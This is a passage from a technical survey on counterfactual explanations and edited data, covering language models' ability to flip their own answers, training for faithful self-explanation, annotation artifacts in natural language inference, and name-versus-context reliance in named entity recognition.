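*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, published in September 2026, reports more favourable results. It tests ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on full-length film reviews and on sentence pairs, where the model decides whether a passage entails a statement. The prompt specified minimal changes, and the last stage had no access to the earlier stages. The table shows the flip rates for selected model sizes.

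| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94% | 94% |

Across all the settings, each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' main results, the larger model of a family had the higher flip rate in 12 of 18 comparisons and tied in one, although they write that their smaller models tended to do better.

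Qwen 2.5 72B could flip 94% of its answers with minimal edits, but o3 could not do this for house prices. Part of the reason is that "minimal" in the September 2026 study only means short. The 72B model changed about 22% of each film review on average, which could be far more than was necessary. The tasks also differ in that a model must locate a price threshold almost exactly, but it can flip a review without locating its boundary, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" takes the review well past any plausible one.

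According to all three studies, a self-generated counterfactual needs checking, however convincing it sounds. They provide little evidence about current models, since the newest model in any of them is o3, from April 2025. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, nor any benefit from longer reasoning. The closest evidence on more recent models concerns explanations in ordinary prose. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that these explanations helped predict the behaviour of models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, with no clear trend by size among the proprietary models.

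### Why an edit fails to flip the answer

A failed flip has at least three possible causes. The model may be unable to predict its own answers. It may have edited the text to change the true label rather than its own answer. Or its answers may be unstable, so the same edit flips the answer in one conversation but not in another.

Instability is the easiest explanation to check. For the income task, Mayne, Kearns and their co-authors wrote 50 versions of the classification prompt and ran Llama 3.3 70B on each, with some randomness in its answers. Of the edits that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under every version. The answers varied only in a narrow band around the decision boundary. Instability therefore probably doesn't explain most of Llama's failures on this task, though its answers might be less stable for longer texts.

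Another reason to suspect that models edit for the true label is that some prompts are worded almost as requests to do so. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked for a change in the review's sentiment in their film-review prompt, but for a change in "your answer" in most of their other prompts. The prompts in the September 2026 study referred to "the classifier", as if it were a separate program. A model could misunderstand even an explicit prompt. In the 30 DeepSeek-R1 70B reasoning transcripts that Mayne, Kearns and their co-authors read, the model never considered whether an edit would change its own answer. It often wrote about the decision boundary as though it belonged to another model that it couldn't inspect.

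The same problem affects successful flips. Madsen and colleagues note that a model that labels and edits texts much as people do would pass the test without any self-knowledge. This might explain some of the advantage of larger models. In the September 2026 study, larger models also made more of their edits inside the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. The study presents this as a sign that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions, but it would also happen if they were just better at the task.

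When the researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to propose at least five edits, predict its own answer to each, and then choose one, its flip rate on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Many of the predictions appeared to be wrong. So failing to consider its own behaviour was not this model's only obstacle.

Texts that the model mislabels would separate the explanations better. In an example printed with the prompts in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, the model wrongly answers that "An animal is running outside" entails that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. Changing "animal" to "cat" makes it answer "no". The true label was already "no", so a model trying to make the true label "no" would have had nothing to change.

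An experimenter could collect many such mistakes, keeping only those that the model repeats in fresh conversations. For each text, the experimenter would ask for two edits, one that makes the model itself give the correct label and one that makes a human give it. The human already would, so the right response to the second request is to leave the text alone. The model's responses, with each edit classified many times, would point to different causes:

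| Result | Likely cause of the failed flip |
|---|---|
| The model leaves the text alone in both cases | It edits for the true label |
| It changes the text only for its own answer, but the answer stays the same | It tries to predict itself and gets it wrong |
| Its answer to the same edit varies between conversations | Its answers are unstable |

When a model's edits flip its answer, researchers should give a second model the same task and information. If the second model's edits work equally well, the first model's success doesn't depend on information about itself that the second model lacks. Madsen and colleagues compared requests about "you" with requests about "a human", but they discarded the texts that the model had mislabelled, which are the most useful for this test.

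### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation, which may be why models do this badly. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tried to teach this skill directly in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. No one has a set of correct explanations to train on, so they built approximate ones with feature attribution.

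The researchers hid one word at a time in each text and measured how far the probability of the model's original label fell. In "I hate waking up early", the most influential word might be "hate". They used this word to write explanations in three styles. The first names the word. The second, redaction, blanks it out in the sentence. The third, the counterfactual, replaces it with a word that suits the model's second most likely label, as in "I love waking up early". They trained two versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, on 50,000 of these explanations for a given task and style, mixed with 10,000 examples of its earlier training data to preserve its other abilities.

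The table shows how often one-word counterfactuals flipped the model's answer in a fresh conversation, before and after training in the counterfactual style.

| Model | Tweets (sentiment) | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B, before | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Tulu 2 7B, after | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Tulu 2 13B, before | 30% | 24% | 5% |
| Tulu 2 13B, after | 60% | 19% | 42% |

Five of the six rates rose. Training the models on the correct labels for the same tasks did not have this effect, so the gains did not come from extra training in classification. The rates exclude replies that changed more than one word or broke the format, so they measure only the edits that followed instructions.

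Some of the improvement carried over to styles the model had not practised. Models that had only learned to name the most influential word in a tweet also became better at blanking out words and writing counterfactuals. This is encouraging because naming "hate" and writing a sentence with "love" in it look like quite different tasks. Transfer to new subjects was weaker. Models trained to name influential words in tweets improved by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news, but training in the counterfactual style did not reliably help with unfamiliar tasks. When the models could change as many words as they liked, the 13B model's counterfactuals for tweets still improved, from 35% to 50%, while the 7B model's got slightly worse.

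Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on the simpler task of predicting whether a given edit would change their behaviour. They collected the edits by having an AI agent investigate odd behaviour in real conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function that returns random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. After training on thousands of such experiments, two Qwen models became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, including edits to a different kind of conversation.

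But this did not seem to depend on self-knowledge. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each on data about itself and on data about the other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. A model can apparently learn its own tendencies from examples, as another model can.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found signs of a closer link. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a hint or some other cue were removed, using explanations that described its behaviour before the training. The training changed that behaviour slightly, so some of the explanations became outdated. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task, even though it had been trained only on explanations of the old behaviour. This happened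 only when the training also discouraged large changes in behaviour.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that a model may leave an influence on its answer out of a prose explanation even when it can detect that influence. Writing a good counterfactual is harder still. The model has to find an edit that changes its answer, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' models only had to evaluate a proposed edit. It also has to determine that no smaller edit would work.

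## Natural language inference

In natural language inference, the label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise does neither. The best-known dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs. Its premises are photo captions, and for each caption crowd workers wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

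Besides deciding what to change, as it would with a film review, a generator editing a sentence pair has to choose whether to edit the premise or the hypothesis and which of the two other labels to aim for. Each pair therefore allows four requests. Researchers often make these choices in advance. For example, Wang and colleagues edited only premises with their multilingual prompts, and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* merged contradiction and neutral into a single "no".

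### One pair, edited on both sides

The premise "A man plays guitar on a stage" entails the hypothesis "A man is performing". Changing the hypothesis to "A man is sleeping" produces a contradiction. Changing the premise instead to "A man carries a guitar across a stage" makes the pair neutral, because the man could be a performer or a stagehand.

If a model gives the right label each time, the premise edit is more informative than the hypothesis edit. The hypothesis stayed the same, so the model must have used the premise, and it apparently distinguishes playing a guitar from carrying one. The label change after the hypothesis edit may have a simpler cause. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that 86% of the SNLI training pairs with "is sleeping" in the hypothesis are contradictions. A model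 could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever that phrase appears, regardless of the premise.

The table shows the answers of an imaginary model that reads only the hypothesis and has learned to link "performing" with entailment and "sleeping" with contradiction.

| Premise | Hypothesis | True label | Hypothesis-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man plays guitar on a stage | A man is performing | Entailment | Entailment |
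| A man plays guitar on a stage | A man is sleeping | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| A man carries a guitar across a stage | A man is performing | Neutral | Entailment |
| A man sleeps on a stage | A man is sleeping | Entailment | Contradiction |

The model gets the hypothesis edit right and the premise edit wrong. The last row shows a useful way to check any flip that comes from editing the hypothesis, by keeping the new hypothesis, writing a premise that makes it true, and seeing whether the answer changes.

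A real model that still predicts "entailment" for the premise about the carried guitar may be ignoring the premise, or it may be treating "guitar" and "stage" as enough evidence of a performance. Changing the premise to "A man washes a car" would help distinguish these cases, since a model that relies on the two nouns should then change its prediction. A prediction of "contradiction" for the carried guitar is harder to call wrong. Román Jaimes points out that SNLI's labels tend to be based on treating a caption as a full description of the photo and presuming that anything important it leaves out is absent.

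### Cues in the hypothesis alone

The imaginary model is plausible. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed that a simple text classifier could label about 67% of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone, compared with about a third by guessing. Its accuracy was 53% on MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied premises.

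The cues come from the crowd workers' habits. The easiest way to write a false statement is to deny the caption, and all 1,784 SNLI training hypotheses with "nobody is" are labelled contradiction. To write something certainly true, workers made the caption vaguer, such as by calling a dog "an animal". To write something that might be true, they added a detail the caption didn't mention, so "tall human" appears 587 times, always with the label neutral.

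To find such phrases, Román Jaimes scores each two-word phrase w for each label l:

score(w, l) = log count(w, l) · log( P(l | w) / P(l) )

The first factor is larger for phrases that occur often, and the second is large when the phrase makes the label much more likely than usual. An older version of the formula uses the count instead of its logarithm. It ranks "in the" first for contradiction because the phrase occurs 33,127 times, although only 42% of the pairs containing it are contradictions. With the logarithm, "nobody is" ranks first.

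A list like this describes the data, but a model trained on the data may not rely on the phrases. Editing the examples can test whether it does. If the model labels "Nobody is performing" a contradiction even when the premise is "The stage is empty", it is relying on the word "nobody". Another test appends a negation to the hypothesis that doesn't change its meaning, such as "and false is not true".

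### Revisions by people

Kaushik and colleagues, whose revised film reviews appeared in the first section, also had people revise 2,500 SNLI pairs. Some workers revised only the premise and others only the hypothesis, with one revision for each of the two other labels. One worker added "with only a camera" to the premise "An Indian man standing on the bank of a river", which changed the label for the hypothesis "He is fishing" from neutral to contradiction. Workers took about four minutes to revise a sentence and earned $0.65 for it. Other workers checked the labels for $0.15 each, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The whole study, including the film reviews, cost $10,778.

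They then trained BERT on different mixtures and tested it on each kind of pair. The table shows its accuracy.

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 3,300 with revised premises | 50.6% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| 3,300 with revised hypotheses | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
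| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Even with 500,000 training pairs, BERT's accuracy fell by 36 percentage points when the premises changed and by 16 when the hypotheses did. The drop may have been smaller for hypotheses because a new hypothesis brings new cues. Kaushik and colleagues also trained an older kind of network on hypotheses alone. It labelled 69% of the original pairs correctly and 53% of those with revised hypotheses, so many of the old cues evidently still worked. It scored 15.4% on pairs with revised premises, far worse than guessing.

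That low figure follows almost entirely from the design. Each original hypothesis is paired with two new premises, one for each of the other two labels. A model given only the hypothesis gives the same answer both times. That answer is wrong twice if it is the original label and right once if it is either of the others. A model with accuracy a on the original pairs should therefore score about (1 − a)/2 on the revised ones, which is 15.5% for a = 0.69. BERT's 54.3% shows that it was using the premise a good deal, though much less reliably than its 90.4% suggested.

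These totals give some information about BERT in general but do not explain any single prediction, because the workers wrote their edits without seeing BERT's answers.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that every test set should come with edits of this kind, written by the experts who built it. They define the local decision boundary around an input x as the set of all nearby inputs with their true labels:

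{ (x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε }

Here d is a distance between texts, and ε sets how close a text must be to x to fall in the neighbourhood. In practice, the experts judge the distance themselves. A contrast set is a sample from this neighbourhood, usually of texts whose true label differs from x's. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels every text in it correctly.

This definition refers to the true boundary, whereas a counterfactual explanation is meant to locate the model's boundary. When a model mislabels an edited text, the two boundaries must differ near that text. But a perfect score doesn't prove that they match, because nobody can write every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of the writing process so that the edits would not be biased towards one model's weaknesses. This makes the sets fairer tests but less efficient for explaining any particular model.

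Experts are slow at editing texts by hand, but Gardner and colleagues doubted that a program could make edits that change the correct label. Li, Lin and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, using a hand-built grammar of English that can parse a sentence, change one feature and write out the result. For example, "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano", but "Alice may be driving a car" does not. On MultiNLI pairs, adding "may" to the premise cut RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 91% to 15%. After training on more pairs with the same edit, the model scored 99%.

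Three experts agreed with the automatic labels on only 76% of the sampled pairs whose label was supposed to change, so the model was not wrong every time. The rule labels every pair neutral if "may" was added to its premise, so the retrained model could have scored 99% just by learning to associate that word with the neutral label.

### Testing an explanation with a new hypothesis

Edits can also test an existing explanation written in ordinary prose. In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) turn the explanation into a logical condition, work out what the model should predict on an edited input if that condition accounts for its original prediction, and compare this with what the model does predict.

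Suppose a model answers "contradiction" for the man playing guitar and "A man is sleeping", and the explanation is "A man who is playing guitar is not sleeping". The test has three steps:

1. Extract the relation between the two terms, here "playing guitar is not sleeping".
2. Replace the hypothesis's term with the other one, which gives "A man is playing guitar".
3. Run the model on the original premise and the new hypothesis. If the mismatch between the two terms was the whole reason for the contradiction, removing it should produce entailment.

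If the model still outputs "contradiction", something else must have contributed to its prediction. The rules for all three labels follow, where h is the hypothesis's term and p is the term the explanation compares it with.

| Model's label | Relation in the explanation | New hypothesis | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | p is the same as h | Replace h with p | Entailment |
| Contradiction | p is not h | Replace h with p | Entailment |
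| Neutral | p does not imply h | One version with p, one with h | Entailment for p, neutral for h |

Classical logic has only true and false, so Sia and colleagues represent the neutral label with free logic, which allows a statement to have no truth value. They score an explanation as 1 minus the distance between the model's answer and the expected one. In the simplest version, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and other versions use the model's probabilities.

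Rewriting the hypothesis is the difficult part. If the hypothesis is "The boy is outside" and the explanation is that tire swings are usually outside, simply substituting terms can produce "The boy is a tire swing". Sia and colleagues therefore gave a language model, GPT-Neo, 20 worked examples for each label and had it extract the terms before rewriting the hypothesis.

Sia and colleagues tested a model that takes a photo, rather than text, as the premise. People labelled new hypotheses for the same photos, and the researchers checked whether their score was higher when the model agreed with those labels than when it did not. On a scale where 0.5 means no separation between the two cases and 1 means perfect separation, the versions of the score ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, and two earlier measures of explanation quality ranged from 0.40 to 0.65.

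Those results leave out the cases where people disagreed with the expected answer, which were 47% of the contradictions. Including them lowered one of the better versions of the score from 0.74 to 0.45 for contradictions. Sia and colleagues blame poor explanations in the dataset. In one case, the hypothesis was "Two men shooting each other" and the explanation was that dogs and men are different species. The new hypothesis, "Two dogs are shooting each other", was still false. The explanation is certainly incomplete, but the rule is also fragile because it works only when the explanation names every reason for the contradiction, which people rarely do.

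### Whether the edits make good training data

Most counterfactual work on inference has aimed to train better models. Kaushik and colleagues found that adding revised pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on revised premises by 20 points over the same amount of original data, but the same workers wrote the training and test revisions, following the same instructions. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on either the 8,300 original and revised pairs or 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and tested it on MultiNLI. The revised pairs gave no advantage, and they made the model worse at the test that adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, even compared with training on only the 1,700 original pairs.

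One reason may be that small edits repeat most of the original text. The mixed data contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, but they still recommend edits for testing.

Joshi and He (2021) offer a deeper explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. For example, a premise describes a woman's two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", which changes the label to contradiction. Because only the verb differs between the two versions, a model that compares them learns that only the verb matters. It may then miss the contradiction when another edit changes "two" to "three".

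They prove a version of this for a simple linear model with valid cues, which determine the label, and accidental ones. If the edits change all the valid cues, the accidental ones appear equally with both labels and their weights fall to zero, as intended. If the edits change only some of the valid cues, the weights of the unchanged valid cues also fall to zero. When the valid and accidental cues are equally strong overall, training on edits is worse than training on plain data if the edited cues make up less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, of the valid cues' total strength.

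To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 1,400 examples each time. The table's columns show its accuracy on pairs with different types of edit.

| Training data | Single-word swaps | Insertions | Changed numbers | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Single-word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
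| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on swaps or insertions helped with the same type of edit but hurt with every other type shown. Training on replaced phrases worked better, probably because they cover a wider range of changes. Adding more types of edit while keeping the number of examples constant also raised accuracy on MultiNLI.

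Because of the workers' habits, the revisions also increased the already large share of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation word. On MultiNLI pairs where the hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise, the model trained on revised data scored 56%, compared with 63% for the one trained on ordinary data. Joshi and He conclude that the edits need to be more varied, and suggest having language models fill gaps in different parts of a sentence.

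### DISCO

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, did almost exactly that, with GPT-3 as the generator. Their program splits a premise into phrases and blanks out one at a time. For "A man plays guitar on a stage", it might ask GPT-3 to fill the gap in "A man [blank] on a stage" so that "A man is performing" becomes merely possible. Nobody knows in advance which phrase will change the label, so the program tries them all and then discards most of the results. Simple rules remove edits that copy the prompt or use a negation word as a shortcut. A second model, DeBERTa, then checks how far each edit raises the probability of the target label l′:

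Δ = p(l′ | P′, H) − p(l′ | P, H)

P is the original premise, P′ is the edited premise, and H is the hypothesis. An edit that has a large Δ and changes DeBERTa's answer would be a counterfactual explanation of DeBERTa, but Chen and colleagues used the edits only as data.

Human annotators agreed with the target label for 83.1% of a sample of DISCO's edits and 82.6% of those from Kaushik and colleagues. GPT-3 was better than the workers at turning contradictions into entailments (92% against 82%) but worse at turning entailments into contradictions (79% against 86%). Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 often produced neutral pairs when it was aiming for a contradiction, while people could add a "not". DISCO's edits were also far more varied, with a Self-BLEU score of 0.23 against 0.79 (lower means less shared wording).

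A RoBERTa model trained only on 75,000 of DISCO's examples beat one trained on 100,000 ordinary SNLI pairs on all ten tests of robustness and performance on unfamiliar data. The amount of data therefore can't explain the improvement, and its variety may well be part of the reason. But filtering the examples with DeBERTa, one of the strongest inference models of its time, also transferred some of that model's knowledge to the smaller RoBERTa model. Chen and colleagues did not test how much this transfer contributed to the improvement.

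### Inference data since 2025

Language models now write much of the data that crowd workers used to write, and they introduce biases of their own. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. BERT correctly labeled between 86% and 96% of the resulting pairs from the hypothesis alone, compared with 72% for SNLI. When asked for false statements, GPT-4 wrote that someone was "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

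These models wrote whole hypotheses, but an edited hypothesis can also reveal its label. In one of the iFlip examples from Wang and colleagues, the fourth rewrite of a hypothesis included the phrase "in total contradiction to the original scene". A classifier that changes its prediction on such a text may be reacting only to the word "contradiction".

Editing the premise avoids this problem, as it did for Kaushik and colleagues. Román Jaimes had GPT-5-mini edit the premises of pairs whose hypotheses contained phrases like "nobody is", and kept the edits that every AI judge accepted. A small model, ELECTRA, scored 89.4% on ordinary SNLI pairs but labelled both the original and the edited pair correctly only 63.5% of the time. A version trained on hypotheses alone never got both right, because the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes.

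Further training on about 14,600 such edits and their originals raised the score from 63.5% to 81.0%, but accuracy on ordinary pairs fell to 84.1%. Mixing in a fresh sample of ordinary SNLI pairs on each pass through the data kept that accuracy at 88.4% with the same gain. However, GPT-5-mini wrote the edits for both training and testing and was also one of the judges. Part of the gain could therefore come from the model learning GPT-5-mini's style, which a test on edits written by people would settle.

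*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight in training to pairs with strong cues in the hypothesis, without using edits. This modestly reduced a measure of the model's agreement with those cues, from 49.9% to 45.0%.

Newer collections may have fewer cues to begin with. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored between 77% and 87% with both texts and between 21% and 28% with the hypothesis alone, which is below chance. The low hypothesis-only scores rule out cues that Gemma could already use. Gemma was probably not trained on SEA-NLI, in which case, unlike the classifiers in the SNLI studies, it had no chance to learn cues specific to the collection.

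## Named entity recognition

Named entity recognition means finding every name in a text and giving each one a type. CoNLL2003, a widely used collection of English news stories, has four types: person, location, organisation and miscellaneous, a catch-all that includes nationalities such as "French". OntoNotes, a larger collection, has 18, including dates and sums of money. Older recognisers, or taggers, tag each word with either a type or a mark meaning "not part of a name". A large language model can do the same job by copying the sentence with brackets around the names.

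The usual score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of marked names that are correct) with recall R (the share of real names that the tagger found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Current taggers do well on ordinary news. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition in the Era of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open models. On CoNLL2003, the best one, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 93.9, slightly above the best older system at 93.6.

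### What counts as a flip

A film review has a single label to flip, but a sentence in named entity recognition can have several. One of Zhan and colleagues' examples, "Inter will be without suspended French defender Joceyln Angloma", contains an organisation, a nationality and a person. After an edit, a tagger might label Inter as a location, mark "Angloma" without the first name, stop marking "French", or start marking "suspended". Only the change to Inter helps explain why the tagger labelled it as an organisation rather than a location. A flip rate that counted any change in the output would count all four as successes.

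To be precise about a flip, write the tagger's output for a sentence x as a set f(x) of pairs, each with a span of words and a type. To explain why span s has type t and not t′, we need an edited sentence c for which:

f(c) = (f(x) − {(s, t)}) ∪ {(s, t′)}

Only the type of one entry changes, although positions shift if the edit adds or removes words. The name must remain in the sentence with the same boundaries, and the other names must keep their tags. Replacing "Inter" with "Paris" might well produce a location, but the new tag would belong to a different name. As usual, the edit must also be short and the sentence natural.

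This rule covers changes of type, but to explain a missed name, the edit has to make a tag appear where there was none. Zhan and colleagues found that 46% of the errors made by BERT-MRC, an older tagger, were missed names and 29% were wrong types. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 14% and 38%.

### "Jordan signed the treaty"

Suppose a tagger marks "Jordan" as a location in "Jordan signed the treaty". It may associate the name with the country, or it may have learned that countries sign treaties. The table shows how two imaginary taggers would respond to some edits. One uses only the name, and the other uses only the context (the rest of the sentence).

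| Sentence | Name-only tagger | Context-only tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan signed the treaty | Location | Location |
| Norway signed the treaty | Location | Location |
| Maria signed the treaty | Person | Location |
| Jordan signed the autograph | Location | Person |

Replacing "Jordan" with "Norway" tests what the tagger has learned about the names, because the context stays the same. If the tagger had labelled Jordan a person and Norway a location, the difference would have come from the names. Here the tag stays the same, so the swap doesn't distinguish the two taggers. GYC's change from London to Chicago was a swap of this kind. Substituting "Maria" does distinguish them, but it also changes the true label, since most readers would take Maria to be a minister or diplomat.

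In "Jordan signed the treaty", replacing "treaty" with "autograph" tests whether the tagger uses the context around the name. If the tag for "Jordan" changes from location to person, the edit is a counterfactual explanation of the original tag. If the tag doesn't change, the tagger may be ignoring the context, or one word may be too weak a hint. "Jordan signed his autograph" would be a stronger hint and better English, but it changes a second word.

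The original sentence doesn't fully determine the true label either, because a diplomat called Jordan could have signed the treaty. A tagger that labels "Jordan" as a person isn't necessarily wrong.

### Whether taggers learn names or contexts

Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, separated the two kinds of evidence on a large scale. They trained one version of BERT on whole sentences and another on single words. To test context alone, they replaced one word at a time with a placeholder in the input to the whole-sentence version. The table shows word-level F1 scores.

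| Collection | Whole sentence | Word only | Context only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL2003 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 51.6 |
| MUC-6 (older news stories) | 96.7 | 76.5 | 73.5 |
| Wikipedia, after training on CoNLL2003 | 75.2 | 58.0 | 52.2 |

Simply giving each word its most common tag from the training data scored 67.7 on CoNLL2003, well above BERT with only the context. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the wide gap on that dataset to repeated names, since 65% of the name words in the test data also occur in the training data. Repetition can't be the whole reason, because the overlap in MUC-6 is almost the same and the gap is only 3 points. MUC-6 has more helpful contexts, with a title such as "Mr" before 35% of its person names.

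The context-only scores are rough. BERT had never seen the placeholder during training, which probably lowered them, but hiding one word of a longer name leaves the rest visible, which helps BERT recognize the entity.

People also struggle to classify an entity without seeing its name. Agarwal and colleagues took 200 cases that an older network had got wrong from context alone and showed them to annotators with the word hidden. The annotators' majority answer was right in 23.5% of cases and wrong in 55.5%, and the rest had no majority. In a sentence about the granddaughter of "____'s Fascist dictator Benito Mussolini", the annotators expected a person, but the hidden word was "Italy". It is therefore often sensible for a tagger to rely on the name.

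They also built a tagger with a form of feature attribution inside it. For each word, the network computes a vector for the word, x_w, and one for its context, x_c, and combines them using two weights, or gates, between 0 and 1:

x = g_w · x_w + g_c · x_c

For words in names, the context gate averaged 0.906 whether the tag was right or wrong. The word gate averaged 0.831 for right tags and 0.651 for wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the tagger relies too much on the word itself. But the averages don't show that changing the context would leave any particular tag unchanged, and the method works only for a network with these gates. When they tried to separate word from context in BERT's attention weights, they got similar values for both and couldn't interpret them.

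### When the context settles the type

A name can mislead a tagger even when the context makes the entity's type clear. For example, taggers tend to mark "Obama" as a person in "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", which is about a Japanese city. For *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) collected 5,275 such sentences from Wikipedia that a popular tagger mislabeled with high confidence and a simple context-only tagger labeled correctly.

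Fine-tuned BERT scored 75.5 on these sentences, compared with 92.2 on CoNLL2003. An older type of network scored 27.6, compared with 93.0 on CoNLL2003. Both did very well on a control set that used the same names in contexts where they are easy to tag, such as Obama the president, so unfamiliar Wikipedia prose wasn't the problem. Neither a larger BERT nor one trained on four times as much data did better. Adding noise to the vectors of names during training, to make taggers use the context more, raised scores on the difficult sentences by about 13 points without hurting ordinary performance.

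Ghaddar and colleagues selected the sentences for their difficulty, so the scores are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary text. The two sets also share names but not wording, so we can't use them to find which word would have changed a tag. But the researchers had a good reason to avoid random swaps. In "James won the league", the name is the only clue to the type, and a random swap could replace a person with a club.

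Adding worked examples to a tagger's input may not fix the problem. *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario* (2022) found that these examples consistently improved results on the easy control sentences when training data was scarce, and suggests that they work by strengthening the tagger's use of names.

Large language models released up to 2025 still had trouble with unusual names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as the surname Adomite, which resembles the mineral adamite. The models found between 59% and 87% of these names, while 11 of the 12 found at least 96% of common American first names. GPT-5 recognised only 12% of the mineral-like names as people's names.

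The name evidently has a large effect on these models' predictions. But Pham and colleagues deliberately wrote sentences that suit both a person and a thing, such as one about finding "traces of" Adomite, so a model that misses a name hasn't necessarily ignored the context. Volunteers recognised about two thirds of a sample of the names that models often got wrong.

Zhan and colleagues conclude, more favourably, that language models don't depend on memorised pairs of names and types. They replaced the type names with symbols such as A and B in both training and testing, and the scores barely changed. But they left the names in the sentences unchanged, so a model could still have memorised that Norway is a country and learned during training that countries are now labelled C. Replacing names such as "Norway" would have been a better test.

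### Zeng and colleagues' Counterfactual Generator

Most edits to entity data serve to train taggers. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Generator*, wanted to help taggers that have only a few hundred training sentences, as is common in medicine. They assume that some hidden common cause links the names in a text to their contexts, so a tagger may learn accidental links between the two. Their program splits each sentence into names and context and recombines them:

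1. It lists all the names of each type in the training data.
2. It replaces a name in a training sentence with another of the same type. In a hospital record, for example, "papillary adenocarcinoma" becomes "cataract".
3. It runs a tagger trained on the original data, which they call the discriminator, and keeps the new sentence only if the tagger recognises the new name.

The tests used three Chinese datasets. CNER and IDiag are medical and have one entity type each, while CLUENER is general and has ten. The table shows F1 scores before and after adding the generated sentences, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older network. An entity could count as found even if its boundaries were slightly off.

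| Collection | Original sentences | LSTM before | LSTM after | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNER | 100 | 43.8 | 55.6 | 47.2 | 47.6 |
| CNER | 300 | 50.9 | 66.3 | 61.1 | 71.4 |
| IDiag | 100 | 55.3 | 62.1 | 58.3 | 67.9 |
| IDiag | 300 | 66.6 | 72.6 | 71.8 | 76.1 |
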